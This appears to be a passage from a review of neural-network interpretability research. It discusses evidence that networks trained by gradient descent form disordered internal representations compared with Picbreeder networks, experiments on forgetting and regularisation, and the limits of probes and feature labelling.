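Kumar and colleagues also found disorder when they checked other combinations of neurons and when they changed the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the possible objection that the disorder comes from looking at one neuron at a time, and that combinations of neurons might be orderly.

Another is that internals don't matter if the output is right. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the function

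$$|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

The researchers built networks by hand in which a single weight could change the slope on both sides of zero, and trained others by gradient descent. They then fine-tuned each network on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again, 20 times. On negative inputs, the hand-built networks kept the original function much better than the trained ones. They lost this advantage when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit their symmetry. Picbreeder networks likewise forgot less when the change fit their structure, such as opening the skull's mouth, but not when the researchers painted an X on one side.

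Internal organisation can therefore affect later learning even when outputs start out equal. However, the test is a better measure of entanglement than of duplication. A network with two completely separate halves would also pass, because training one half on positive inputs would leave the other unchanged.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only in networks within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues added a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more regular internals. A transformer trained this way on division modulo 97 generalised in about a twelfth of the training steps needed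 by one with only a standard penalty on large weights. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both this study and the original skull paper, so tests by other groups would be useful.

The two methods in the original comparison also differed in several ways. Picbreeder altered both the structure and the weights of its networks, while gradient descent changed only the weights. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. The skull network from this version was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth.

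The most important difference may be in the data. A single picture of a skull shows that it is symmetrical but not that its mouth can open, whereas Picbreeder's visitors had compared many variations along the way. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation, but they did not test this. Their experiment shows that good outputs don't guarantee an orderly internal representation, but it doesn't measure how disordered the representations in large models are.

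### Concepts that researchers already have

A probe can find only the concept its labels describe. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but the same limit returns when researchers name those features, usually by comparing them with known concepts. Most features in Simon and Zou's protein study matched no database label. A study that reports only the matches will make a network look more like a human expert than it is.

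Even a good match does not show how the network organises the concept. A probe for whether a pixel belongs to the skull's mouth would probably work on both skull networks, since both draw the mouth, but only the Picbreeder network has a weight that opens the mouth. Sheppard and colleagues complain that interpretability research mostly describes representations without evaluating their quality.

An expert's label also depends on the examples the expert saw. Suppose an ornithologist looks at the photographs that most strongly activate a feature, and all of them show hawks in flight. "Hawk" is a reasonable label, but the feature might respond to any dark shape against a bright sky. Photographs of perched hawks and flying gulls would help distinguish the two explanations. Even a correct label would not show that the network uses the feature.
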